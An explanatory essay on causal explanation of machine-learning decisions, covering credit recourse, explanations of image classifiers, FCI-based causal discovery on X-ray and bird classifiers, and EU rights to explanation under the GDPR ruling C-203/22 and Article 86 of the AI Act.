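Suppose that 90% of past borrowers with a landline repaid their loans and only 60% of those without one did, because people with landlines tended to have steadier incomes. A bank trains a classifier that approves applicants with landlines. A rejected applicant can get a landline and win approval, but their chance of repaying is still 60%. If many people do this, having a landline stops being a useful predictor of repayment, and the bank has to retrain its classifier, which may then reject the same people. Paying off another debt might improve an applicant's chance of repaying and, with a better classifier, their chance of approval.

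The mark classifier's decision does not depend on the outcome. Antibiotics may cure the patient, but the next film from hospital A will still carry the mark, so the classifier will again output 1.

König and colleagues want recommendations to aim at improvement and the decision system to detect that improvement. This needs more causal knowledge than recourse does. A bank needs to know how an action would change an applicant's features to recommend a way of winning approval, but it also needs to know what makes people repay if it is to recommend a way of becoming a better borrower. Its records may not show this, just as the pneumonia records did not show why asthmatic patients survived.

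### Explaining an image label

Loan applicants can understand a list of changes to income and savings, but few patients could make sense of a list of changed pixels. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) define an explanation as a set of pixel values that meets three conditions. The set must be enough to produce the label, whatever the other pixels are. At least one of its pixels must belong to an actual cause, which in the simplest case is a smallest group of pixels whose change would alter the label. No smaller set may meet both conditions.

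An image can have several such explanations. The ears and nose might be enough for a classifier to label a picture "cat", and so might the tail and hind paws. Each pair is a good explanation. Chockler and Halpern criticise an earlier definition under which only all of these parts together would count as an explanation.

They also consider how to explain a negative result, such as "no tumour" on a brain scan. In practice the conditions hold only for most images, so they measure how often each one holds. This causes a problem when a disease is rare. If one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, fixing almost any single pixel at its actual value leaves the label "no tumour" in about 999 scans out of a thousand. The pixel would be an excellent explanation by that measure, but it would not reassure anyone.

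Their remedy is to consider only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and to require both probabilities to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely sites. A radiologist might similarly point to the most suspicious region and explain why it is harmless. Another option is a net of healthy pixels spaced too closely for even the smallest tumour to fit between them. This uses medical knowledge about the size of tumours, but not about their causes.

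Chockler and Halpern treat the pixels as causes of the label and assume that no pixel affects another. They suspect that pixels in real images do affect one another, and say that no current approach takes this into account.

### Learning the causes of a model's predictions

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) explain predictions using features that people can name, such as fluid around the lung, rather than pixels, which are often the wrong units for a medical explanation. They record these features and the model's prediction for many images, and use an algorithm called FCI to infer a causal graph. FCI tests which variables are independent of each other once others are known. It can distinguish a feature that may cause the prediction from one that is correlated with it only because of an unrecorded common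 cause. The only causal fact they supply is that a prediction cannot affect the contents of an image.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial images of simple shapes. Vertical bars and circles made a certain response more likely. Rectangles did not, but they tended to appear with circles. A network learned to predict the response with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features, as someone might by oversight. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions and attributed the association with rectangles to something missing from the list.

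They next studied a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. They gave FCI 26 features of each bird and ran it on 50 resampled versions of the data. FCI most consistently picked out the shape and pattern of the wings and the shape of the tail. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, only highlighted regions of the picture, which does not show whether a wing's shape or its pattern mattered.

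The last experiment used 239 chest X-rays, about half from patients with pneumonia, and a network that was 75% accurate. FCI most consistently identified fluid around the lung, collapsed areas of lung and hazy patches as possible causes of the prediction. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia.

The evidence from the chest films is weak. The healthy films all came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so each of the seven findings could occur only in the pneumonia group. A network that recognised that group by any means, even a printed mark, would have made predictions that correlated with the findings. FCI can sometimes detect such a hidden common cause, but in some of the resampled datasets it could not rule one out. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information about factors such as scanner settings and could not check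 the graph against the truth.

Editing the images would be a more direct test. They describe a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Google's image-labelling service labelled "gun". When someone coloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This crude intervention suggested that skin colour affected the label. But Sani and colleagues' approach needs only a model's past predictions, so outsiders could use it even if a company refused to let them run the model.

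### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A court in Vienna asked the EU's highest court what this means.

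On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The central requirement is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German site on data protection. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). If it believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

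The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Baron's example of Alex shows the risk. A company could truthfully report that a higher income would have changed the result but leave out the other data that would also have changed it. That answer would hardly enable Alex to challenge the decision, so the duty to describe the principles actually applied should rule it out.

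Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess people's credit. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The organisation must then describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

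On a literal reading of the Act, the right in Article 86 already applies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations. But the right covers only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, and it may have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

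Both rights require causal knowledge of the decision, namely which data the system used, how they affected its output and, under Article 86, what part that output played in the final decision. The organisation does not have to know what causes the outcome that its model predicts. Dun & Bradstreet could meet its duty by explaining how the customer's data lowered the score, without showing that anything in those data makes people less likely to pay a €10 phone bill.
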